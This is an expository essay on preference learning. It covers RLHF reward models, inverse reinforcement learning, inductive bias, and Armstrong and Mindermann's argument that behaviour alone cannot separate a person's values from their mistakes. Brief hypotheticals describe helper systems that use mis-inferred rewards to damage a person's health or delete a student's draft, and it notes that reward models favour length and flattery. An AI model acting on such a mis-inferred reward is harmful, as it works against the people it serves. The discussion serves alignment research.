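# Whether human preferences can be learned without fixing the basis for generalising them

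## What it takes to extend a preference to new cases

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from evidence such as choices between two options, ratings, corrections, and demonstrations of a task done well. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. Early applications were in control problems such as robotics, and chatbots are now the best-known case. People judge a limited number of cases, but the finished system also meets cases that nobody judged, some of them unlike any it learned from. Extending the old judgments to these new cases requires some basis for generalising, and researchers disagree about what that basis is and whether somebody must fix it in advance.

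Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the problem of extending preferences to new cases the value generalization problem. He writes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had the chance to show it, say by running away from one. The same is true of many other outcomes, including the effects of technologies that do not exist yet. A learned copy of a person's values can match everything the person has managed to communicate and still assign any value to the rest. The problem grows with the range of outcomes a system affects, since software that picks the next song needs to be right only about songs.

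### Learning from comparisons

The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, engineers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences between pairs of answers and train another model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Third, they have the language model produce answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

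People compare answers because there is often no correct answer to grade them against. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both. A reader may well prefer one, but there is no correct poem to check them against.

To turn such choices into scores, engineers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B is

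P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, judges pick A three times out of four. Practitioners usually write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative. The formula then becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

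The reward model supplies these scores. In the common design that Lambert describes, it is a language model with a small extra layer, a linear head, attached to its final internal state. That state is a long list of numbers computed from the prompt and the answer. The head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get one score. Training reduces a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human's choice. When the two answers score the same, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to about 0.05 when the chosen answer is 3 points ahead and rises to slightly above 3 when that answer is 3 points behind.

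The Bradley-Terry formula has known limits. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) argues that a single score per option is not enough, because no set of scores can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert adds that preferences drift, even over one long labelling session, and that a reward model reduces many dimensions of preference to one number.

Even if one number per answer is enough, there must be a way to assign that number to a new answer. In a chess league, each player's record determines their strength rating. In language-model training, answers take the place of players, and there are often more answers than comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore examines whether the Bradley-Terry formula is sound in this setting and what explains its success. An answer that has never been compared with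 another has no record, so its score can come only from what it shares with answers that do have one. What counts as shared depends on the numbers passed to the linear head.

### Learning from demonstrations

People can also show what they want through their actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number for each situation and action, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell formulate it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), aims to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

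Learning the reward behind a person's behaviour has an advantage over copying the behaviour, because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as Ng and Russell put it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction that quotes them, uses a self-driving car as its example. A car that only copies a driver's movements fails on a road where those movements no longer fit, but an engineer who knows the driver's reward can compute new ones.

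Infinitely many rewards can explain the same expert behaviour, so *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour ill-posed. The simplest example, which appears in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is a reward of zero for everything. Under that reward all behaviour is equally good, so the expert's behaviour is optimal.

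Each method therefore brings its own way of choosing. Maximum-margin methods look for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide gap. Maximum-entropy methods keep a probability for every possible course of action, or trajectory:

P(trajectory) = exp(w · f(trajectory)) / Z(w).

Here f lists the totals of chosen features along the way, such as time spent above the speed limit or the number of lane changes, w holds a weight for each feature, and Z(w) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that, when fitting the weights, the direction of each adjustment is the feature counts in the demonstrations minus the counts expected under the current weights. If the expert changes lanes less often than expected, the weight on lane changes goes down.

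All of this takes the list of features f as given. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng explicitly assume that the expert's reward is a linear combination of known features. Their algorithm produces behaviour that scores nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own reward, though it may never recover that reward. This is good enough for a car that stays on familiar roads, but it may not be on a new kind of road, where two rewards that led to the same behaviour before can lead to different behaviour. The algorithm also cannot learn a consideration that is missing from the list. If the expert slows down near schools and no feature marks schools, the algorithm will attribute the slowing to the listed feature that fits it best, perhaps narrow streets, and the car will then slow down on every narrow street.

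### Why data need a bias

Both ways of learning thus depend on which features the learner represents. A feature here is a property of a situation or an answer, such as correctness or length, that a learner can represent and attach value to. Both also depend on how readily the learner relies on each feature. Together, these two factors form the basis for generalisation, which determines how feedback extends to unseen cases. Inductive bias is a broader term for whatever makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit the training data equally well, such as a tendency towards simple rules or a training procedure that strengthens some features faster than others.

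The classic reason to doubt that enough data would make a basis unnecessary is an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* works through. Every emerald examined so far is green. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green, and the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well. But the two hypotheses conflict over any emerald first examined after t, which would be blue under the first and green under the second.

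Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is a cheat because its definition mentions a date by imagining a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green). Speakers of that language would need a date to define "green". The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so neither their grammar nor their meaning shows which is right. Goodman's own solution, which he called entrenchment, was that people rightly go with "green" because they have used it, or words that cover the same things, in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose, but gives no further guarantee that the choice is right. A machine has no such history unless its makers or its earlier training provide one.

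The grue problem also applies to human ratings. If raters favour the honest answer in every case they judge, their ratings fit the rule that honest answers are better. The ratings fit equally well the rule that honest answers are better in the judged cases and flattering answers are better in all others. Nobody would propose the second rule, but the ratings themselves don't exclude it.

The no-free-lunch theorems quantify the same difficulty. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a learner that predicts each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners, including some that predict the opposite of whatever came before. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another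 three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. Averaged over the eight histories, every learner is right half the time, the same as random guessing.

Describing bowls by their features still leaves every labelling of the untasted kinds possible. If the features are temperature, colour and smell, with two values each, there are eight kinds of bowl. After the learner has tasted six, there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. David Wolpert proved more generally that, for learning problems of any finite size, every learner has the same expected error on cases outside its training data when averaged evenly over all possible problems.

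Critics of the theorem have concentrated on the words "averaged evenly". To give every labelling of the unseen cases equal weight is to assume a universe in which the past carries no information about the future, and it is no surprise that learning fails there. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) presses a related point, that the theorem matters in practice only if real problems look like that, and that a preference for low complexity is enough for learning on low-complexity data. (How complex a rule is depends, within a fixed margin, on the language that describes it, so Goodman's riddle does not quite go away.)

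Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that he uses the even average as a tool and never advocated it. He concludes from the mathematics that a learner's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the actual distribution of problems, and that knowing this distribution is uneven is not enough to choose a learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he still needs to justify treating all learners as equivalent. They keep a weaker claim that does not require an average: for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well.

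The weaker statement is the one that matters for preferences. It rules out a learner that learns from data without any bias, but it still allows for many good learners. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms are justified relative to a model, an explicit set of candidate rules that the user supplies along with the data.

A bias can have a good deal of structure, as in De Font-Reaulx's proposal for the scorpion case. He is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, since scorpions threaten health and the cousin presumably values health. He argues that people value some things as means to others, so a system could use a causal model to infer new values from known ones. This is a much better guide to unprecedented cases than correlations between one person's tastes and another's. It is also a substantial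 basis for generalising, and it presupposes that the system has the more fundamental values right and knows what the person believes about causes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what the system should do for someone who values smoking because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless.

### The same data with opposite verdicts

A small calculation shows how much can depend on the basis. Suppose every training pair contains a correct, long answer and a wrong, short one, and the raters choose the correct, long one. Let correctness be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let length be 1 for long and 0 for short. The learner represents both features internally, but at different scales, with correctness running from 0 to 1 and length from 0 to 2.

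Its reward is linear:

reward = a × correctness + b × (2 × length),

with both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In this set-up each nudge is proportional to the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer in the learner's own numbers. That gap is 1 for correctness and 2 for length, so b always grows twice as fast as a. After any amount of training a equals some number k and b equals 2k, and the reward is

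k × correctness + 2k × 2 × length = k × (correctness + 4 × length).

The scale used to measure length affects the learner twice. It changes how fast the weight on length grows, and it has a further effect when the learner applies that weight to a choice it has never seen, such as one between a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

| Scale of correctness | Scale of length | Learned reward, divided by k | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer |
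|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | correctness + 4 × length | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | correctness + length | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 × correctness + length | 4 | 1 |

Swapping the scales reverses which answer the learner rates higher. The learners in the top and bottom rows were trained on the same data and have the same accuracy and loss on every training pair at every step, so no score on the training data could distinguish them. If training stops when both assign 99% probability to the raters' choices, the learner in the top row gives the long wrong answer a 94% chance of being the better one, while the learner in the bottom row gives it 6%.

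Further training on the same pairs does not help. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a linear rule can separate the data perfectly, gradient descent on a linear predictor converges to the direction of the maximum-margin solution, the one that keeps the training examples as far as possible from the boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the weights keep growing without limit while their direction settles. In the example, the weights already point in that direction after the first step, with one part correctness to two parts length, so longer training only makes the learner more confident. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses large margins to explain why some rules that fit the data generalise well, but margins are distances, so they depend on how the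 learner scales its features.

The starting point also matters, and for longer than the theorem might suggest, because Soudry and colleagues found that convergence is very slow. If the learner in the top row starts with a weight of 10 on correctness, it ranks the short correct answer first. It still moves towards the length-heavy direction in the end, but with a step size of 1 it would need more than 70 billion steps before the ranking reversed.

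Unlike in the toy case, a real reward model's features shift during training, and the theorem covers deep networks only in a restricted setting. Still, real reward models are biased towards length and flattery, and the toy case shows one way such a bias could arise without any rater preferring a long wrong answer.

Data that separate the features do help. Adding pairs in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one makes the maximum-margin solution give length zero weight. But someone has to collect those pairs, which usually requires suspecting that the model might rely on length. Answers also have many other properties, and no sample will separate all of them.

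### Three readings of the question

Whether a system can learn preferences "without fixing the basis" for generalising them depends on what the phrase means. A system cannot learn them with no basis at all, because Goodman's grue problem and the no-free-lunch results show that data alone does not determine how to extend judgments to new cases.

It may mean instead that no designer chose the basis. This could easily be true of the learner in the example. Length might vary twice as much as correctness inside the network because of the network's design or the text it trained on earlier, without anyone having decided that it should. Systems with an unchosen basis certainly exist, but it is uncertain whether their basis is close enough to the one people use. The theorems do not settle this, because the answer depends on facts about the world, about people and about training.

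Learning preferences without fixing the basis for generalising them may also mean letting later feedback revise that basis. The designer supplies an initial basis, and the system changes its features, or how much it relies on them, when people correct it. This also requires assumptions, because some rule has to determine which other cases a correction applies to. If someone complains about a long, wrong answer, the system might penalise long answers, answers on that topic, or only that answer. A poor initial basis does less damage in such a system if the feedback that would expose it arrives in time.

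Researchers have taken four broad positions on how much of the basis for generalising to fix in advance. Some hold that human behaviour alone can never determine how to generalise, citing a theorem on irrational agents which shows that the same behaviour fits many different combinations of goals and mistakes. They think somebody must add assumptions about what people value or how they err, and they try to find out which assumptions would be enough. Others expect the world, together with pretraining on large amounts of human text, to supply most of the right concepts, so that feedback only has to pick among them. A third group wants to learn the basis from people as well, for instance by asking them which features matter or which situations they regard as alike. A fourth would have the system keep several generalisations that fit the evidence, and ask or hold back where they conflict.

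## The case that behaviour alone cannot fix the answer

Suppose an observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation, including how they would answer every question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer still could not tell what the person wants. People's behaviour reflects their mistakes as well as their values, and it does not by itself show which is which. This argument is the main theoretical support for the view that somebody has to add assumptions about people to infer their preferences. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of several milder ambiguities, but most are harmless or disappear with more varied data.

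### Ambiguities that more data can remove

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. These rewards must satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which require that in every situation the action the policy picks brings at least as much long-run reward as each alternative. Many rewards satisfy them, including a reward of zero for everything.

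Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the rewards that fit the same behaviour by whether an experiment could tell them apart. Doubling every reward, or adding five to each, is like counting in cents instead of dollars. The optimal choices stay the same in every environment, so no data can remove the ambiguity, but it is also harmless. They call this representational unidentifiability. They put the zero reward in the same category but set that case aside.

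They use the term experimental unidentifiability for cases where two rewards differ but make the same behaviour optimal in the environment at hand. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on the way. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, it values y, and the distances show roughly how much.

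With full control over the environment, an experimenter could measure the whole reward quickly. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between many pairs of states at once, so that each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. They find the worst state in the same way. In every other state, they then offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent has no preference. For 1,000 states and a precision of one part in a thousand, this takes about 30 experiments. As Amin and Singh acknowledge, nobody has that much control over a person's life, but the result shows that this ambiguity comes from too little variety in the data.

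A related ambiguity appears when the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it takes better actions more often but not always. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that such behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, a number Φ attached to each state. The reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r. Here β is the discount factor, which is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so the bonuses cancel out. They need not cancel in an environment where the same actions lead elsewhere. This is why Cao, Cohen and Szpruch can resolve the ambiguity with demonstrations from sufficiently different environments, or from one environment under two discount factors.

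Economists face a wider version of the problem, because they often don't know people's beliefs either. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), different combinations of discount factor, reward and beliefs can produce the same behaviour unless the researcher adds restrictions. Someone who leaves home under a grey sky without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, or may not expect rain. Sometimes the reward is obvious, as when a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Researchers can then infer the server's beliefs from behaviour, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs.

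All these results assume a particular link between reward and behaviour, either perfect optimality or noise of a known kind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the standard models of this link are well known to be wrong in most applications. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the observer assumes no particular link.

### A person as a planner and a reward

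Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward, which gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner p is a function that turns a reward into a policy, and it contains everything about how the person gets from wanting to doing, including forgetfulness, false beliefs and biases. If the observer sees the policy π, the pair is compatible with it when

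p(R) = π.

They assume the observer knows π completely. Watching the person for longer would add nothing, because every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour in every situation.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, so p(R) = π holds for every R. The theorem also states that for any planner p that can produce π, there is some reward R with p(R) = π. Someone who loses every game of chess, for example, could be a bad player who wants to win or could be losing on purpose. Behaviour therefore narrows down the reward only if the observer already knows something about the planner.

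A second result shows that a system that has to act for the person anyway cannot rely on a cautious policy to do tolerably well whatever the person wants. The regret of a policy under some reward is how much less it earns than the best policy for that reward. Whatever policy the system follows, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017).

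The proof pairs each reward with its mirror image. Say a task lasts 100 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and under some reward the best policy earns 100 and the worst earns 0. A policy that earns 70 has a regret of 30. The mirror-image reward gives 1 minus the original at every step, so the same policy now earns 30, the best policy earns 100, and the regret is 70. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. If every link between evidence and reward is possible, no observation favours either reward over the other.

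Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. The robot might distrust that reading and bake cakes instead, but without further assumptions, the reading it gets for baking cakes could equally be the faulty one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound for any sufficiently varied set of candidate rewards. If a system knows only that somebody wants it in one of two places, it can do no better than alternate, and it then loses half the attainable value whichever place was right.

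The bound concerns the worst case over all rewards, including absurd ones, so it does not estimate how badly a real system would do. It is also unsurprising, as Everitt and colleagues admit of their own theorem, because a learner that allows every possible link between evidence and reward effectively has no evidence. One referee of a draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* objected that the bound was not new and advised the authors to emphasise their results about simplicity (NIPS, 2018).

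### Five explanations of one choice

A woman sets her alarm for six so that she can run before work. When it rings, she presses snooze. Most people would say that she wants the run but gives too much weight to the next ten minutes in bed. That explanation is a planner-reward pair, and it fits her behaviour. So do three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, and so does the sensible pair with both its planner and its reward negated.

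| Pair | How she decides | What she values | What a helper that maximises this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Overweights immediate comfort | Running and health, and some extra sleep | Helps her get up |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Does what she does, whatever she values | Nothing | Anything, since all outcomes are equal |
| Greedy planner | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Doing exactly what she does | Makes sure she snoozes |
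| Anti-greedy planner | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Not doing what she does | Makes sure she doesn't snooze |
| Sensible pair, upside down | Pursues the opposite of what she values, with the same bias | Not running, poor health | Keeps her from running and damages her health |

The indifferent planner ignores its input, so it returns the observed policy even when the reward is zero. For the greedy planner, Armstrong and Mindermann construct a reward that is 1 for whatever she does in a given situation and 0 for anything else, and a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward will then reproduce her behaviour exactly. The last two rows come from a double negation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as if it were its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

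−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the negated pair fits whenever the original does.

The anti-greedy helper's reward penalises everything she does. It therefore gets her out of bed, which looks like success, but it would also keep her from eating breakfast and from waiting for a gap in the traffic before she crosses the road.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

No-free-lunch results usually stop applying once the learner prefers simple explanations, and the pairs in the lower rows look contrived enough that this preference would rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A simplicity prior gives each explanation a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program.

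Any compatible pair already contains the behaviour, because a program can produce π by applying p to R. The shortest program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. In the other direction, a few extra lines turn a program for π into a degenerate pair. To get the indifferent planner, for instance, a programmer adds an instruction to ignore the reward and return π. With K for complexity and c for a small number of bits,

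K(any compatible pair) ≥ K(π) − c

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c.

The degenerate pairs are therefore within 2c bits of the simplest pair that fits.

The upside-down pair (−p, −R) is only two minus signs longer than (p, R), and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity fails to distinguish a reasonable reward from its negative. That is slightly too strong, because under a prior that halves with every bit, ten extra bits make a pair about a thousand times less likely. But it is not certain which pair would be longer, since negating the upside-down pair gives back the original, and in some languages the upside-down pair might be shorter. The prior's bias towards one pair depends on details of the programming language, and no observation of the person can correct it.

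The argument also depends on the sensible pair being longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. If the sensible pair is 1,000 bits longer, the prior makes it 2^1000 times less likely. To support the conjecture, they point to anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number sways a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A description of a sensible planner has to include how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

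Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair contains information that is not in the behaviour, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians, for example, explain the same behaviour differently. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate standard decision theory, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add, as an indication rather than a proof, that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple way to derive people's values from their behaviour.

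### How well the simplicity argument holds up

Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some languages their result is plainly false. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Such a language would not help an observer much, because its designer would already have to know which pair was right. To exclude such languages, they restrict the claim to "reasonable" ones, in which operations such as negating a pair or applying a planner to a reward have short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, which is one reason they call their results semi-formal. A referee asked for an upper limit on the constant c in the draft, because the result means little if c is large.

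The conjecture is weaker. The sensible pair is certainly complicated, but so is a human policy, and the argument depends on the pair being more complicated than the policy. Perhaps a person's brain contains something like values and a flawed procedure for pursuing them. The shortest program for the person's behaviour might then work by computing those two things and combining them. In that case the sensible pair would be about as short as any other, and the degenerate pairs, which must contain a program for the behaviour, would be slightly longer.

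The reply relies on the fact that the sensible pair also determines, for every situation, how far the person's decision falls short of what would serve them best. The degenerate pairs determine this only trivially, since the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that every decision is as bad as possible. A program that yields both the behaviour and these shortfalls should be longer than one that yields only the behaviour, unless the shortfalls follow from the behaviour in some simple way, and nobody has found such a way. One referee first called this assumption strong and unjustified, then found the explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. But if the shortest program for the behaviour already computes the person's values and biases, it needs no extra length to yield the shortfalls. Whether it does is an empirical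 question about brains. Even if it does, the sensible pair would be simpler by only a few bits, and that advantage would again depend on the language.

Simplicity has a good record in physics, and the same reasoning does not discredit it there. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No data could separate the two theories, but a physicist can use either one for predictions, so the choice has no practical consequences. The choice matters for preferences because two pairs that predict identical behaviour can give a helper opposite goals.

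In response to Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, a commenter proposed using everyday observations to rule out the bad pairs. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which he took to be enough to reject the reward under which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious rules eliminate the degenerate pairs, but said that a vast number of other wrong pairs would remain and that ruling them all out would amount to writing the right reward by hand. The sandwich also counts as evidence against that reward only if we already assume that people don't reliably choose what they most want to avoid.

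Some of the remaining pairs are quite plausible. In a comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a reader considers someone who drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. One observer concludes that the person would rather not need coffee and drinks it out of weakness. Another concludes that the person wants heroin and abstains by mistake, since people who try it behave as if they want more. Both accounts fit everything the person does. Asking the person doesn't show which is right, because in Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up an answer is also behaviour, and treating it as sincere and accurate requires an assumption about the planner.

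Looking at how someone reaches a decision could help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and calls. She may want the money and call because the odds she calculates from her cards favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confident play makes her think his hand is better. These rewards are exact opposites, but both lead to the same call. An observer who could see inside her brain could in principle tell which reasoning she used, but would first need to know what the quantities there stand for.

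### Learners that do not search for short programs

No practical system ranks explanations by Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Rohin Shah, who included Armstrong's shorter version in a series of posts on value learning, notes that the proof is specific to this measure. He thinks it suggests a similar problem for regularisation, the methods machine-learning engineers use to favour simpler models, but it does not clearly carry over.

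Armstrong and Mindermann tried other ways to exclude the degenerate pairs of planner and reward. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not exclude the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy. The greedy pair seems slower because its planner has to run the policy once for every available action, but a planner that can read the reward's source code can avoid this repetition. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because one of the two is always trivial in each degenerate pair.

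Suppose engineers train one neural network as the planner p and another as the reward R, adjusting both until together they predict what people do. The training loss depends only on the prediction p(R), so it is the same for every pair that gives the same prediction. Which of these pairs training produces depends on the networks' inductive bias, including their design and starting weights. That bias may favour a sensible division between values and mistakes. The theorem does not rule this out, but it implies that good predictions are no evidence for it.

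Reward models for chatbots avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a rater's choices follow the reward model's scores, apart from random noise. If raters regularly pick the more confident of two answers because the confidence misleads them, the formula cannot represent this mistake, and the reward model scores confidence as something people value.

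### What the theorem leaves open

Separating raters' values from their mistakes is a different problem from the one in the example of correct, long answers and wrong, short ones. In that example the raters made no mistakes, but their choices did not show which feature mattered. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the raters would choose between a short correct answer and a long wrong one. If they would choose the long wrong one, the observer still cannot tell whether they value length or are fooled by it. An observer who knew exactly which mistakes the raters make, but only had data from pairs in which the correct answer was the long one, would still not know how to score a short correct answer against a long wrong one. A complete method therefore has to solve both problems.

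A referee pointed out that engineers usually use inverse reinforcement learning to imitate someone who performs well. A system that only has to do what people already do can copy their policy, mistakes included, without dividing it into a planner and a reward. The division matters when a system is supposed to be better than people are at getting them what they want, or to act in situations where it can't copy them.

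The theorem also does not imply that a designer must write down the missing assumptions. A network trained on human text might learn to classify some actions as mistakes, since people often write about one another's mistakes. Those classifications would still depend on something besides behaviour and simplicity, namely the network's tendency to treat what people write as a guide to what they value.

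Partial assumptions can be informative. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a person who acts badly at first because they are still learning a task. It proves that under some assumptions about how the person improves, an algorithm will learn their reward to a guaranteed standard, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

People also divide behaviour into values and mistakes all the time, and they often agree on the result. Anyone who hears about the alarm clock will probably say that the woman wanted to run. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest.

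## Which assumptions about people would be enough

In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that predict exactly the same behaviour. No observation can confirm such an assumption, so he treats it as part of the definition of what a person wants. In practice, it changes the starting probabilities of the pairs or adds an extra update when a certain kind of evidence comes in. Researchers have proposed several candidates. Some resolve much of the ambiguity, but all of them fail in some cases.

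### People usually do what is best for them

The most common assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe its standard form, Boltzmann rationality:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice).

When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

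The assumption fixes the planner, so it excludes the indifferent, greedy and upside-down pairs. An observer doesn't need to know β, because doubling β and halving every utility gives the same choices. A wrong β therefore only rescales the inferred utilities, which is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong β never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies, and that any other error in the model can change that ranking.

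A system that needs to learn only the best policy can rely on weaker assumptions about people. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model still yields that policy if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. A model that assumes people choose flawlessly is not robust to any departure from that assumption.

The woman with the alarm clock breaks this condition if she snoozes most mornings. Most people would call snoozing a mistake, but it is her most frequent action, so someone using the Boltzmann model would infer that it is best for her. Observing more mornings would only strengthen that inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list other errors that don't average out because they tend in one direction, including loss aversion, anchoring and misjudged probabilities.

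Assuming a particular bias helps a system learn a person's preferences only if the person has that bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that instead assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that they enjoy writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

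*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulated people to measure how much assuming the wrong bias harms reward inference. It compared a learner that had the correct model of each person's irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further off, and the Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

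### People mean what they say

Armstrong's own first candidate is that expressions of regret are accurate. He imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, then says they are happy if it was the sword and unhappy if it was the phone. Let α be how much more they value having the sword. Let β (a new use of the letter) be the value of saying "happy" in general, with γ added after a sword and δ added after a phone. If the person is rational,

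β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0.

If the person is perfectly anti-rational, both signs flip. Neither assumption constrains α, because the gift was random. If the observer also assumes that the regret is accurate, α must be at least zero, so the observer can conclude that the person values the sword at least as much as the phone.

The anti-rational reading is still possible, in which the person wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but fails to. Armstrong's remedy is to let the person influence which gift arrives. If they try to get the sword and are then pleased with it, the anti-rational reading has to treat them as competent at getting gifts and incompetent at talking about them, which takes longer to describe than competence at both. Simplicity alone could not separate the pairs, but it starts to help once a normative assumption is in place.

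This works only while the assumption stays simple. People praise presents they dislike when a formal relative is watching, and one reader of the post imagined someone who regrets every choice. A rule about when regret counts would have to cover such cases, and the longer the rule gets, the less simplicity helps separate real values from complicated mistakes.

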